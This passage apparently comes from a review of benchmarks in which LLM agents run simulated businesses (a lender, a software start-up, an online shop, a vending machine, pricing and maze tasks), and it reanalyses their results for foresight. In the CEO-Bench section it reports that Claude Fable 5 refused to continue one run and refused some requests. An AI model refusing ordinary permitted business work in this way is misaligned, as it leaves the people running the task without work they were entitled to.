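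Qwen3.5-397B failed even though it often ran forecasts and checked the market. In month 0 it looked at the bank balance and market rates, ran a forecast and concluded that the risk was low. From month 1 to month 17 it ran 25 more forecasts and looked up market data 20 times, but it never raised money or closed the books. Most of the forecasts compared loan growth of 0.89% a month with growth of 2%.

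In month 18 the model moved to a 3% growth plan. Over the next three months, the loan book shrank from $29.3 million to $28.3 million and then $27.5 million. No action in the simulation sets loan growth directly, so the 3% was an assumption in a forecast, but the model seems to have treated it as a decision about the firm. It never checked the bank balance between months 18 and 24.

Cash then fell steadily. The model ran three forecasts in month 30 and four in month 31, when it changed the growth assumption to zero, but did not act on them. It requested emergency funds in month 33, with $261,000 left, and the firm ran out of money before any arrived. By then the model had made about 100 tool calls, 45 of them forecasts, and had never opened the firm's financial documents.

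In the two logs, GPT-5.4 worked from old figures, and Qwen3.5-397B trusted projections that the firm's own records contradicted. Neither log shows an agent overtaken by a sudden change in the economy. GPT-5.4 also identified the danger in its first month and then did nothing about it. Agents in SMB Bench also failed to act on problems they had identified.

### When the firms ran out of money

Han and colleagues write that most failures cluster around months 40 to 60, when outside conditions turn from favourable to adverse, but their own figures suggest that failures are less concentrated in those months. If five runs all end between months 40 and 60, the standard deviation of their last months can't be more than 11. The standard deviation is 14 or 15 for GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.1, Mistral-Small and Mixtral, which never survived. Llama-3.3-70B's average run was over by month 38.

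The published figures fit much better if the failures fall into two separate clusters. Three runs ending in month 33 and two ending in month 59 would average 43.4 with a standard deviation of 14.2, close to the published 43 and 14 for GPT-5.4. For Claude-Haiku-4.5, two failures in month 33, two in month 59 and one survivor reproduce the published 63 and 40. Similar splits, shifted by a month or two, fit the figures for every other model in the table.

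On this reconstruction, about 19 of the 43 failures came around month 33 and the other 24 between months 58 and 62. Other arrangements could produce the same averages, so the exact counts are uncertain. But the two logs fit this pattern. Qwen3.5-397B's firm failed just after month 33, and GPT-5.4's nearly failed in month 34 before failing in month 59. An average of 43 or 50 months may therefore fall in a period when hardly any firms failed.

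The first group of bankruptcies comes before the supposed change in conditions. A firm that is already bankrupt in month 33 can't have failed because it did not foresee a shift in month 40.

### What the economy was doing

Han and colleagues call months 40 to 60 adverse. The simulator's economic data start in January 2015, so those months run from May 2018 to January 2020. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates US recessions, dates the pandemic recession from a peak in economic activity in February 2020 to a trough in April 2020. Those are months 61 and 63, just after the adverse period.

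| Month | Date | US economy | In the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | January 2015 | Central bank's policy rate near zero | Firm starts with $15M |
| 24 | January 2017 | Unemployment below 5%, policy rate below 1% | GPT-5.4's cash peaks at $40.3M |
| 33–34 | October–November 2017 | Stock-market volatility near its record low | First bunch of failures |
| 40 | May 2018 | Unemployment at 3.8% | Stated start of the adverse period |
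| 47 | December 2018 | Policy rate reaches 2.25–2.5%, share prices fall sharply | GPT-5.4's cash is recovering |
| 58–62 | November 2019–March 2020 | Low unemployment until the pandemic arrives | Second bunch of failures |
| 61–63 | February–April 2020 | Recession | Stated recovery phase |

According to FRED, the public database that supplies most of the simulator's economic series, unemployment stayed between about 3.5% and 4% from month 40 to month 60, then reached almost 15% in month 63. Han and colleagues write that the surviving agents benefited from a recovery after month 60, but in the data, the worst part of the whole period falls in those months.

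Their reading is easier to defend if "adverse" refers to the cost and availability of money. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates from late 2015 to December 2018, and volatility jumped twice in 2018. A firm that first needed money in 2018 probably had worse odds of getting it than one that asked in 2016 or 2017. An attentive agent could have seen interest rates rising for more than two years before month 40 and reasonably raised money before they rose further.

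That explains why waiting was costly, but not when the failures happened. In the autumn of 2017, rates were still low and the stock market was unusually calm, so conditions for selling shares were about as good as they get. By the end of 2019, the Federal Reserve had cut rates three times.

The economy also has little direct effect on the firm in the simulator. Under the documented rules, margins and customer growth change by random amounts each month, and the share of payments the firm collects varies randomly around 97% and never falls below 85%. None of these depends on the economy, so borrowers don't miss more payments in a recession, and an agent could not have used missed payments to predict one, as a real lender might. A downturn affects the firm mainly by making outside money harder or more expensive to get.

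### Trouble inside the firm

The firm's accounts show a more likely cause of the early failures. Han and colleagues write that most agents' cash stayed near the initial $15 million, but in their results table, average peak cash ranges from $39 million to $78 million for every model except Qwen3.5-9B, which reached $100 million. Llama-3.3-70B raised no money in any of its five runs and still peaked at $38.8 million, so the firm seems to accumulate roughly that much when nobody does anything.

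Much of this money probably came from customers repaying old loans. The firm started with about $50 million lent out, and by month 19 Qwen3.5-397B's loan book had fallen to $29.3 million. When customers repay faster than the firm lends, cash rises and the business shrinks. GPT-5.4 described the firm as strongly cash-generative despite the shrinking loan book. It's less clear why cash then fell by more than $4 million a month, but in GPT-5.4's run the fall began around month 24, when nothing unusual was happening in the economy.

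The rerun in *Procedural Graphs* complicates this explanation. The paper describes three crises, hidden from the agent, in months 32, 59 and 112. They cut loan repayment rates from 98% to 90%, then to 60%, then to 40%. The first two dates closely match the two clusters of failures. But repayment rates of 60% and 40% are impossible under the original rules, which set a floor of 85%. Either the Google researchers used a modified simulator or the original contained events that its documentation omits.

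If the original runs included these crises, the agents had even less chance to anticipate them. The market data follow real history, and nothing in September 2017 or December 2019 signals a collapse in loan repayments. One failing agent in the rerun checked the market shortly before the first crisis and found the VIX at a very low 10.51. The crises also can't be the whole explanation, because that agent's firm had lost $5.4 million in a single month by month 29.

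The agents did fail to look ahead in one respect. They did not foresee that repayments from old loans would eventually run out. A finance manager who read the loan book each month could have worked this out without any view on whether the economy would change.

### What the survivors were preparing for

The strongest evidence for anticipation is the cash the humans built up in the first 20 months, almost two years before the stated change. They made only about 0.2 tool calls a month, or roughly 26 in eleven years, so they can't have been following many indicators closely.

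The agents may have had a general expectation that near-zero interest rates would not last, which was sensible in 2015. But that expectation was not tied to a date, and it would have led to the same early fundraising if rates had stayed low for another ten years. Precaution explains the agents' behaviour at least as well as foresight does, and EnterpriseArena has no comparison world that could distinguish the two explanations.

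Qwen3.5-9B's recorded reasons don't fit either explanation very well. In month 0 it looked at the bank balance, the market and a forecast and concluded that the risk was low, just as GPT-5.4 had. By month 3 it had nevertheless requested funds, because the loan book was shrinking and "we need to grow the portfolio aggressively". The resulting reserve may have saved the firm, but at least at the start the model requested the money for expansion rather than protection.

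The scoring rule is another reason to raise money, whether or not a downturn is coming, because it rewards revenue and cash. GPT-5.4's log includes a note about this. The humans' behavior is also consistent with that motive, since one of them sold about $152 million of shares in a firm whose shares were worth $105 million at the start.

Cash balances alone aren't enough to distinguish these motives. But GPT-5.4 and Llama-3.3-70B made almost no attempt to build a reserve for any reason, and several other models raised too little. Mistral-Small and Mixtral raised about $10 million per run, and more of their firms seem to have got past month 33, but none got much past month 60.

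### Later runs with more models

A later version of the study covers 23 models in four agent frameworks, and 15.4% of its runs survive to the end, so the low survival rate extends beyond the first eleven models and a single harness. Han and colleagues now trace the failures to observation, the timing of actions and the amount of capital requested. Both logs fit this explanation, since GPT-5.4 did not make the observations it needed and Qwen3.5-397B requested capital too late. The humans' much larger requests fit it too.

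The Google rerun has fewer models but far more runs of each, with 50 test runs per model and setup. Each model ran alone and then with a procedural graph, a small map of steps with advice on when to take each one and what to avoid. A second call to the same model turns the relevant part of the map into advice for the current step.

| Model | Survived alone | Raised alone ($M) | Survived with guidance | Raised with guidance ($M) |
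|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 152.1 | 58% | 130.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 26% | 27.2 | 40% | 30.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 21.8 | 34% | 38.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 0 | 0% | 9.4 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 survived in 44% of its runs, far more often than most models in the original study, though the simulator may have changed, so the rates aren't directly comparable. It raised about as much as the less active of the two humans, or more, so at least one model will build a large reserve without special guidance. Still, more than half of its firms went bankrupt, and about a quarter of all its firms failed between the start of the second crisis in month 59 and the start of the third in month 112.

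Two runs give little information about how often a model survives. Gemini 3.1 Pro survived one of its two runs in the original study and 6% of its runs in the rerun. If its true survival rate is 6%, it would survive at least one of two runs about 12% of the time, so the original result could easily be luck. Differences between the simulators may also have contributed to the gap.

Guidance clearly helped Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gains for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok are smaller, and with 50 runs per setup, either could be due to chance. *Procedural Graphs* attributes the improvements to "anticipatory fundraising", in which agents ask for money during stable months. For example, one piece of advice is to request funds once the firm's projected cash would last for less than a safety margin, because funds arrive late. This rule uses the firm's accounts and does not require an economic forecast. It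 is a precaution, but it also lets an agent respond to a cash decline that has already begun.

The rerun logs show why such a rule would help. In month 31, an unguided Grok agent had $14.2 million after losing $7.4 million in a month, but it saw no risk of bankruptcy. It requested $20 million in month 32. A month later it had $683,000 left and tried to borrow, but the simulator rejected the request because the first one was still open.

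Another Grok agent, which kept a running summary of past events, had noted a request for $18 million in month 26 and was still waiting for the money in month 29. It then tried repeatedly to request more, but entered the amount as 18 instead of 18 million. The simulator rejected these attempts too, because the earlier request was still open. The agent had recognised the danger in time but couldn't get the money when it needed it.

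The researchers also let a model revise the map over ten rounds, using records of failed and successful runs. They started with an agent that never survived alone. The first revision made the agent check its cash and forecast how long the money would last before deciding on funding, and survival in 20 validation runs rose from 0% to 45%. The second added a step for reading its own notes, and survival rose to 80%. With the final map, the agent survived 85% of 20 separate test runs.

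These agents had an advantage over the original ones because their map came from earlier runs of the same simulator, with crises in the same months. The map could in principle have included the crisis dates, although the instructions for revising it were to give general advice. The two largest improvements came from looking at the firm's cash and remembering what the agent had already learned, neither of which involves knowing the crisis dates.

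## Do newer and stronger models prepare better in other simulated businesses?

In the lender simulation, larger models did not survive more often than smaller ones. But the lender could prepare only by raising money, and stronger models might do better in a business with more ways to prepare. CEO-Bench, the simulated software start-up, has many more. The agent begins with $1 million and no customers. Over 500 days it sets prices, buys advertising, funds product development and negotiates with corporate clients, and the run ends if cash falls below zero. It can't raise outside money, so any reserve has to come from the initial $1 million or from sales.

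### Two sets of results

Chen and colleagues ran each model three times for their first version, published in June 2026.

| Agent | Bankrupt runs (of 3) | Longest run (days) | Best final cash ($M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 500 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 500 | 21.3 |
| Rule-based policy | – | 500 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 500 | 0.39 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 500 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 500 | 0.07 |
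| GLM 5.1 | 3 | 324 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 231 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 226 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 176 | 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 37 | 0 |

Twenty of the 30 model runs ended in bankruptcy, some of them very early. Grok 4.20 never got past day 37, probably too soon for a change in the economy to be the cause. Chen and colleagues also ran a 50-day version, in which only GPT-5.5 made a profit. Most models therefore had trouble running the firm even without a change to prepare for.

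The rule-based policy sells to a single customer group at fixed prices, spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for that group, and adds $750 a day of advertising from day 20. It adjusts server capacity to recent usage and stops all optional spending if cash falls to $100,000. Raising that threshold to $300,000 made no difference, so the spending cutoff apparently never took effect. Even allowing for the advantages described earlier, the policy's result shows that a firm in this market could earn $15.8 million without preparing for any turn in the economy.

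In the July revision, the best runs come from two newer models, Claude Fable 5 with $12.6 million and GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million. Both fall short of the rule-based policy.

Some press reports give a much higher figure for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, for example, puts its best run at $47.15 million. That number comes from the results published in June, although the table above leaves Fable 5 out. Chen and colleagues noted on their project page that one of Fable 5's three runs stopped because the model refused to continue, and that in the other two, Claude Opus 4.8 received some requests that Fable 5 had refused. Opus 4.8 therefore produced part of the $47 million run. The rule-based policy scores $15.76 million in both versions, which suggests that the simulator changed little. The mixing of models may explain the difference, but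 so may chance, since each figure is the best of very few runs.

Reporting the best run favours erratic models. An agent that makes $21 million in a third of its runs and goes bankrupt in the rest has about a 70% chance of making $21 million at least once in three runs. GPT-5.5's average over its three runs is $7.1 million if the bankruptcies count as zero. Claude Opus 4.8 finished above its starting balance only once, so its average is below $10 million. The rule-based policy therefore also beat the two best models in the June table when results are averaged.

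Because all the runs share one seed, we can't tell how a model would do in another market, and a model whose habits happen to suit this one looks more capable than it is. For example, if an agent tends to cut spending halfway through any run, and the economy on this seed happens to weaken then, the habit will look like foresight.

### Could an agent see the downturn coming?

The hidden, wave-like economic index in CEO-Bench imitates a purchasing managers' index, a survey-based measure of business conditions. Each customer group responds to it through a multiplier:

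M = max(M_min, M₀ + β·(index − neutral level) / neutral level)

Here M₀ is the normal value, M_min is a floor and β is the group's sensitivity. With M₀ = 1 and β = 2, an index 10% below neutral would reduce that group's demand by 20%. Depending on the group, a weak economy can also lower what customers will pay and slow corporate deals. An agent could prepare by cutting advertising, building up cash or shifting towards less sensitive groups.

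How early an agent could notice a decline depends on the length of the wave and on how late the published averages appear, both of which the paper leaves as parameters. For example, if the wave lasts 250 days and 30-day averages appear 15 days after each period ends, then without random disturbances the first lower figure would appear 45 to 75 days after the peak. By then the economy would be near its average level, with the low point still 50 to 80 days away. An agent that reacted at that point would be late but could still save some cash. The disturbances could easily hide a first small decline, so a careful agent might wait another month for confirmation.

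An agent could therefore probably see part of even the first downturn coming by comparing readings over several months. The harness clears the agent's action history at the start of every simulated week and keeps only the instructions and a memory file, so the agent has to write down what it has learned about the cycle. Chen and colleagues did not measure any skill related to the economic cycle, so it is unknown whether any agent kept such notes and acted on them.

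### Forecasts, plans and targeted spending

Chen and colleagues compared the models' weekly forecasts of cash four weeks ahead with the actual balance, which is the measure closest to foresight. In the June version, Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest average error, and GPT-5.5 also did better than the average of the remaining models.

The comparison covers only forecasts from the first four weeks, when most firms were still in business. A start-up has few customers at that stage, and its balance depends mostly on what the agent decides to spend. A good forecast shows that the agent understands its own plans and costs, which is useful, but it is weak evidence that the agent understands the economy in month ten. The same dollar error is also a larger percentage error when a firm has less cash. A miss of $50,000 is a 5% error for a firm left with $1 million and a 100% error for one left with $50,000.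 Models whose firms were about to fail would therefore have larger percentage errors even if their dollar errors were the same.

A program that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote on day 77 of its best run is better evidence of looking ahead. The program simulated the firm's groups of subscribers over the next 26 weeks under several scenarios, from disastrous to optimistic, that varied the size of the market, the share of prospects who sign up and the rate of cancellations. The projected final balance ranged from about −$8 million to $30 million. Planning across such a range is a reasonable way to prepare for bad times, whatever their cause. It is closer to precaution than to anticipation, because no scenario included a downturn at a particular time.

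Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also wrote more "if this happens, do that" plans in their memos. Chen and colleagues measured this by counting the word "if", which doesn't show whether a model follows its plans. GPT-5.5 scored well on this count and still went bankrupt in two of its three runs. Chen and colleagues measured adaptation as the time between the rival's first improvement and the word "competitor" appearing in the agent's files, which shows how quickly the agent noticed the competition but not whether it responded.

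The rival's launches raise the quality customers expect, and they get larger as the run goes on. The rival catches up faster with general improvements to the agent's product than with improvements made for one customer group. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 spent almost 90% of their development money on improvements for particular groups. Kimi K2.6 spent only 10% of its money that way, and the share for the other models was 43%. This spending prepares the firm for the next launch, but the two models may have chosen it either for that reason or only because it won customers at the time.

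Claude Opus 4.7 did the opposite, repeatedly cutting spending after setbacks. It survived all three runs, but its best run ended with 39% of the starting money. In Claude Fable 5's best run in the July version, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 because the agent was paying for customers, development and capacity, but it later grew to $12.6 million. A rule of always protecting cash would have prevented that early spending.

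### What removing the rival shows

Chen and colleagues tested how much the changing market matters by running Claude Sonnet 4.6 against progressively weaker rivals, and then with no rival. In the normal setting, the rival can match a random 20% to 50% of the agent's accumulated general improvements. Reducing that share made the task much easier, and removing the rival made it easier still. They conclude that the changing environment is a crucial part of the difficulty.

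The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than that, because removing the rival takes away the changes but also lowers the quality customers demand. Even an agent that knew every launch date would earn more without a rival, since it could keep the same customers with less spending. A fairer comparison would include a rival whose pressure stays constant at the same average level. If agents did well against constant pressure but badly against rising pressure, the change itself would be the problem. Running the rule-based policy with and without the rival would also show how much an agent with no foresight loses when the rival is present.

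### A shop that rewards constant attention

In a simulated online shop, agents often stopped running the business, which left them unable to prepare for anything. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent 2,000 yuan in cash, a 1,000-yuan deposit and room for 50 products. The shop runs for 365 days, and the agent can act every 12 hours. It chooses from 98,843 real products on the Chinese wholesale site 1688, and the simulation uses each product's actual daily demand from June 2025 to May 2026. The shop holds no stock and orders each item from a supplier once a customer buys it.

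Demand has predictable peaks, such as the shopping festival on 11 November, and the agent knows the calendar date. It has to prepare early because a new listing starts at 20% of normal exposure to customers and takes 14 days to reach 100%. For example, the shop's market report for 10 June recommends gifts for Father's Day on 15 June, but a gift first listed on 10 June would have only about 49% of normal exposure by the holiday. An agent that remembered the date and listed the gift on 1 June would have full exposure by then.

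Shi and colleagues tested eight models in two harnesses, running each combination three times. ReAct is a minimal harness with the shop's own tools. Hermes adds code execution, planning tools and ways to save notes and procedures. Three people with no experience of online selling also ran the shop. The table shows selected results. The activity column gives the share of decision points at which the operator used at least one tool, in the least active 30-day period of the run.

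| Operator | Final assets (thousand yuan) | Activity in weakest 30 days | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 217.6 | 100% | 8,311 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | 59.5 | 22% | 1,366 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 52.9 | 66% | 4,831 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | 40.9 | 99% | 7,257 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Hermes | 35.6 | 32% | 1,138 |
| Rule-based policy | 24.5 | 100% | 3,236 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, ReAct | 20.7 | 11% | 815 |
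| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ReAct | 6.6 | 31% | 660 |

The best combination earned about a quarter of what the human beginners did, and its results varied a lot between runs. The humans acted at every decision point, while many agents acted less and less over time, and more of what they did was a response to events. In ReAct, Qwen3.7-Max was active at 68% of decision points in the first quarter of the year and 23% in the last. Over the same period, checks for supplier problems rose from 14% to 34% of its tool calls. It still dealt with price changes and late deliveries, but it had largely stopped looking for new products.

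This decline costs money even if demand never changes, because a listing's exposure fades after the first two weeks. By Shi and colleagues' formula, a product left alone for three months after its peak keeps only about half its exposure. The agents sometimes gave explicit but mistaken reasons for doing less. In one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that the shop could not recover, and did nothing at 355 of the remaining 523 decision points. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 acted on the mistaken premise that removing weak products would send more customers to the others, although each product attracts its own demand. Its range shrank from 47 products to three. Qwen3.7-Max once stopped filling empty places 83 days before the end because it mistook day 285 for the end of the year.

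Activity explains only part of the gap between the humans and the models. GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct made nearly as many tool calls as the humans but ended with less than a fifth of their assets. The humans were also better at matching products to the season. Shi and colleagues ranked all the products by demand in each month and calculated the average rank of those for sale. The humans' average rose from the 56th percentile in June to above the 80th in December and January, while the models' averages rose less or less consistently.

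This ranking can't distinguish anticipation from quick adaptation. Neither can the related score for seasonal reallocation, which compares each month's products with the agent's own yearly mix. Suppose fans are at the 90th percentile for six months and the 10th for the other six, and heaters are the reverse. An agent that always sells the right one averages 90, compared with 50 if it offered its yearly mix all the time. An agent that switches a month late each season averages about 77, which is still two thirds of the 40-point gain. To identify anticipation, researchers would have to check whether the agent listed heaters before demand for them rose.

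The harness also affects how much the agents do and how well they do it. Seven of the eight models ended with more assets in Hermes than in ReAct, and Qwen3.7-Max nearly tripled its result. In CEO-Bench, however, agents took fewer steps and earned less when Chen and colleagues replaced their minimal harness with Claude Code and Codex, which are designed for programming. The June version reports this for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and the July version for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's low score may therefore partly reflect a harness that encourages it to finish quickly.

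### A profitable year without a crisis

Strong models can keep a simpler business running for a simulated year. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco, which involves finding suppliers, negotiating by email, restocking and setting prices. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs. Claude Opus 5 followed with $11,182, while the older GPT-5.5 averaged $7,524. According to Andon Labs, the best models tend to find good prices and keep using their tools at a steady rate all year. The loss of activity in MerchantBench is therefore not inevitable over a simulated year.

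Vending-Bench 2 does include some change. Sales depend on the season, weather and day of the week, deliveries can be late, and a trusted supplier can go out of business. A sensible agent takes precautions such as keeping spare stock and knowing a second supplier.

None of this tests anticipation. The machine costs $2 a day and the opening balance alone would cover that fee for 250 days, so a slow season hardly threatens the business. The agent goes through each season only once, so it can't learn the seasonal pattern from its own sales in time to use it. The score is the final balance, which depends on negotiation, pricing and reliable restocking as well as preparation, so an agent could top the leaderboard by buying cheaply and reacting promptly to every problem.

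Success in Vending-Bench 2 also carries over poorly to CEO-Bench, where the market changes. Claude Opus 4.7 turned $500 into almost $11,000 on average in Vending-Bench 2 but lost money even in its best run of CEO-Bench.

### Better forecasts, but perhaps not better preparation

Newer models are clearly better at keeping a stable business profitable. The stronger models in CEO-Bench also forecast their own cash more accurately, at least early on, and at least one of them could build a detailed model of its future. The evidence that more capable models prepare better is much weaker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 survived most often in Google's rerun of the lender simulation but went bankrupt in two of its three CEO-Bench runs. Claude Opus 4.8 never went bankrupt in CEO-Bench and made $27.8 million in its best run, but in MerchantBench it let its product range shrink. If stronger models had a general ability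 to prepare, their advantage should carry over between businesses more consistently than this.

CEO-Bench could test the question directly with a small change. Its economic formula sets where in the wave a run begins. Shifting that starting point by half a cycle would turn each downturn into a boom without changing the underlying rules. An agent that anticipates downturns should then shift its saving and spending cuts by about half a cycle too, and begin them before its own sales fall.

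## Do agents act ahead of patterns they could work out?

Shifts that follow a regular pattern are the fairest test of foresight, because an agent can predict them from what it has already seen. It doesn't need advance notice, such as the festival dates in CoffeeBench, or have to guess when a recession will start. With some patterns, though, an agent that always reacts one step late can do nearly as well as one that anticipates the shifts.

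### What it costs to be one step late

Suppose a shop earns p·(2b − p) in a season, where p is its price and b is the best price for that season. Charging e too much or too little lowers profit by e². The best price is 10 in spring and autumn, 14 in summer and 6 in winter. After each season, one agent, the copier, works out what the best price was and charges it in the next season. Another agent always charges 10.

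| Season | Best price | Maximum profit | Copier's price | Copier's profit | Profit at a fixed price of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 10 | 100 | 6 | 84 | 100 |
| Summer | 14 | 196 | 10 | 180 | 180 |
| Autumn | 10 | 100 | 14 | 84 | 100 |
| Winter | 6 | 36 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Year | | 432 | | 368 | 400 |

The copier earns 85% of the maximum, less than the 93% earned by the agent that never changes its price. An agent that charged what was best in the same season a year earlier would earn the full 432 from the second year on.

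Lagging costs less when the best price moves less between decisions. If the shop sets a new price every month and the best price follows a smooth wave between 6 and 14 over the year, the copier earns 98% and the fixed price earns 93%. A score of 98% in the monthly version is therefore not evidence of foresight. For a smooth wave, copying beats the best fixed price only when the cycle is longer than six periods.

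### Prices that drift or follow a wave

The pricing task in EconEvals includes both slow drifts and faster cycles. The agent's profit on a product is

(p/α − c)·q

where p is the price, c the unit cost, q the quantity sold and α a hidden number that changes over time. The quantities sold also depend on prices only through p/α. If α rises by 10%, the best price therefore rises by 10% and the best possible profit stays the same.

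In the runs with a linear drift, α changes by the same amount each period, at most 0.5% of its starting value, so the best price can rise or fall by up to half over 100 periods. In the other runs, α follows a sine wave with a height of 25% to 50% of its starting value. Judging by the agents' notes, each wave lasts 10 to 20 periods.

Every period starts with a fresh conversation, but the agent can look up all its past prices, sales, costs and profits and read its own notes. Its instructions are to explore and to avoid settling on a poor price. They don't mention that demand changes, so the agent first has to discover that there is a pattern to predict.

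Fish and colleagues tested eight models released between May 2024 and November 2025. The scores are profits in the last 50 periods as a percentage of the maximum.

| Model | 1 product | 4 products | 10 products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 96.8 | 84.5 | 71.9 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 77.9 | 58.9 |
| o4-mini | 88.2 | 74.2 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5 | 74.8 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.6 | 75.0 | 66.8 |
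| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.3 | 68.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 69.6 | 46.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.8 | 53.2 | 39.1 |

A copier's score can be calculated from the demand formula. In one published run, a product has a unit cost of 1.72 and a best profit of about 41.7. If that product's best price drifts in a straight line, a copier that is always one period late loses less than 0.1% of the maximum profit, even at the fastest drift. If the best price follows a 15-period wave of average height, the copier earns about 95% of the maximum, while a price fixed at the middle of the wave earns about 78%.

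Gemini 3 Pro's 96.8 is therefore about what a perfect copier might score on a mix of drifts and waves. GPT-5's 88.6 is well below that, so lagging by one period can't explain its errors. Fish and colleagues don't measure how far each model's prices trail the best ones, but they plot these two models' prices and publish samples of the models' notes. They found that Gemini 3 Pro closely anticipated the changing market in 10 of the 12 one-product instances.

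Gemini 3 Pro's notes from one run show that it worked out that the best price was falling by about 0.04 per period, so in period 98 it subtracted 0.04 from its last price and charged 14.50. It had also noticed that a price slightly behind the trend in period 90 had earned 41.65 instead of 41.66, which shows that a short lag costs little.

GPT-5's notes appear to cover the same product, since the best profits and the direction of the drift match. By period 82, GPT-5 had noticed that demand was shifting downward, but it had not projected the drift forward. It had spent the last twelve periods testing prices between 17.20 and 17.78, and it planned to try 17.24 next. By Gemini's trend, the best price was then about 15.1, and 17.24 had been best about 50 periods earlier. GPT-5's latest profit was still only about 6% below the maximum.

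The difference is clearer when conditions follow a cycle. In one of GPT-5's runs, a price of about 12.68 earned 27.6 in periods 12, 22 and 23 but much less in periods 15 to 18 and 25 to 28. This ten-period cycle is visible in GPT-5's own summary. GPT-5 suspected a cycle or noise, yet thirteen periods later it still described 12.68 to 12.69 as the likely best price under typical conditions. In another run it did better, planning its price around an expected peak in demand.

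In its notes, Gemini 3 Pro numbered the steps of a ten-period cycle and noticed that demand at step 6, on the way down, was almost the same as at step 9, on the way up. It then based its price for period 56 on what had worked in period 49. An agent that copies the previous period can't do this. These notes are the clearest sign so far of an LLM agent acting ahead of an unannounced change.

Some of the notes also contain mistakes. The formula for reported profit divides the price by α before subtracting the unit cost and multiplying by the quantity sold. In a sample record, a product with a unit cost of 1.72 sells 24.76 units at a price of 20. Without the division by α, the profit would be about 453, but the reported figure is 40.92. An agent that knew the formula could calculate α from each record and extrapolate it. In one run, Gemini 3 Pro instead attributed the gap to a hidden cost of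 about $15 per unit.

Its score also fell to 71.9 with ten products. A one-period lag probably doesn't lower the score that much more with ten products than with one, so most of the drop likely comes from the difficulty of finding ten good prices at once.

### Low regret without foresight

Earlier work on changing conditions often used a measure that can't detect foresight. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, had GPT-4 and other models choose repeatedly between two options, each of which carried a loss that changed over time. After every round the model saw the losses of both options. Park and colleagues measured regret, which compares the agent's total loss with that of the best single option, chosen in hindsight and kept throughout:

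Regret = Σ ℓₜ(aₜ) − minₐ Σ ℓₜ(a)

Here aₜ is the agent's choice in round t, ℓₜ(a) is the loss from option a in that round, and both sums run over all rounds. A method is "no-regret" if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

The losses followed a straight line in some tests and a sine wave in others. Park and colleagues used GPT-4o for the 200-round versions because feeding the full history to GPT-4 was too expensive. In most cases, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, and it was sometimes lower than with standard algorithms.

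But an agent can have almost no regret and still miss a trend completely. Suppose option A's loss rises steadily from almost 0 to 10 over 200 rounds, while option B's falls from almost 10 to 0. An agent that never switches loses about 1,000 with either option. An agent with perfect foresight uses A for the first half and B for the second, and loses only 500. An agent that picks the option with the lower average loss so far stays with A until almost the last round, because A's low early losses keep its average below B's. It makes the wrong choice throughout the second half and loses about 1,000, but its regret is close to zero because it does about as well as an agent that never switches.

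Park and colleagues found that the models tended to base their choices on sums or averages of past losses. They also define a stricter measure, dynamic regret, which compares the agent with the best option in each round. The averaging agent does badly on this measure, with a dynamic regret of about 500. But the measure still wouldn't separate foresight from copying, since an agent that picks whichever option was better in the last round also loses about 500 in total.

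The sine-wave test has a different problem, which is that even an agent choosing at random would normally have low regret. This is because each option's loss averages about 5 over time, and the waves usually move through a large part of a cycle, or more than a full one, between rounds.

A sequence in which the better option alternates every round is more informative, because averaging and copying both fail on it. GPT-4 recognised the alternation and predicted the next loss. Park and colleagues also added some noise to a similar sequence, in which the better option still alternated perfectly. With the noise, they could no longer show that the regret of GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo grew more slowly than the number of rounds.

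The form of the model's memory also mattered. In a sequence that alternated for a while and then settled on one option, GPT-4 beat the standard algorithms when it saw every past loss but did much worse than them when it saw only the totals. Totals don't preserve the order of events, so an agent that records only totals loses the pattern. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, recommends that researchers compare different kinds of memory and show that an agent's behaviour changes after a shift. A copier would pass the second test, because it measures adaptation.

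### Escaping a spreading fire

Copying doesn't help an agent that has to commit to a whole plan at the start. In *FD-Bench*, Zhu, Zheng and Jin (2025) asked models to find a way out of a maze while a fire spread through it. In one example, the shortest route takes 8 steps, but the fire advances one square every two rounds and cuts it off. The shortest safe route takes 10 steps, and a planner can identify it only by working out where the fire will be. The models saw the fire spread for six rounds before they had to write out their full route.

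| Model | Success in static mazes | Success with changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.8% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4 | 74.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.6% | 0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.6% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 0% |

Only the first two rows tell us anything about foresight, because the other six models could hardly solve a maze in which nothing moved.

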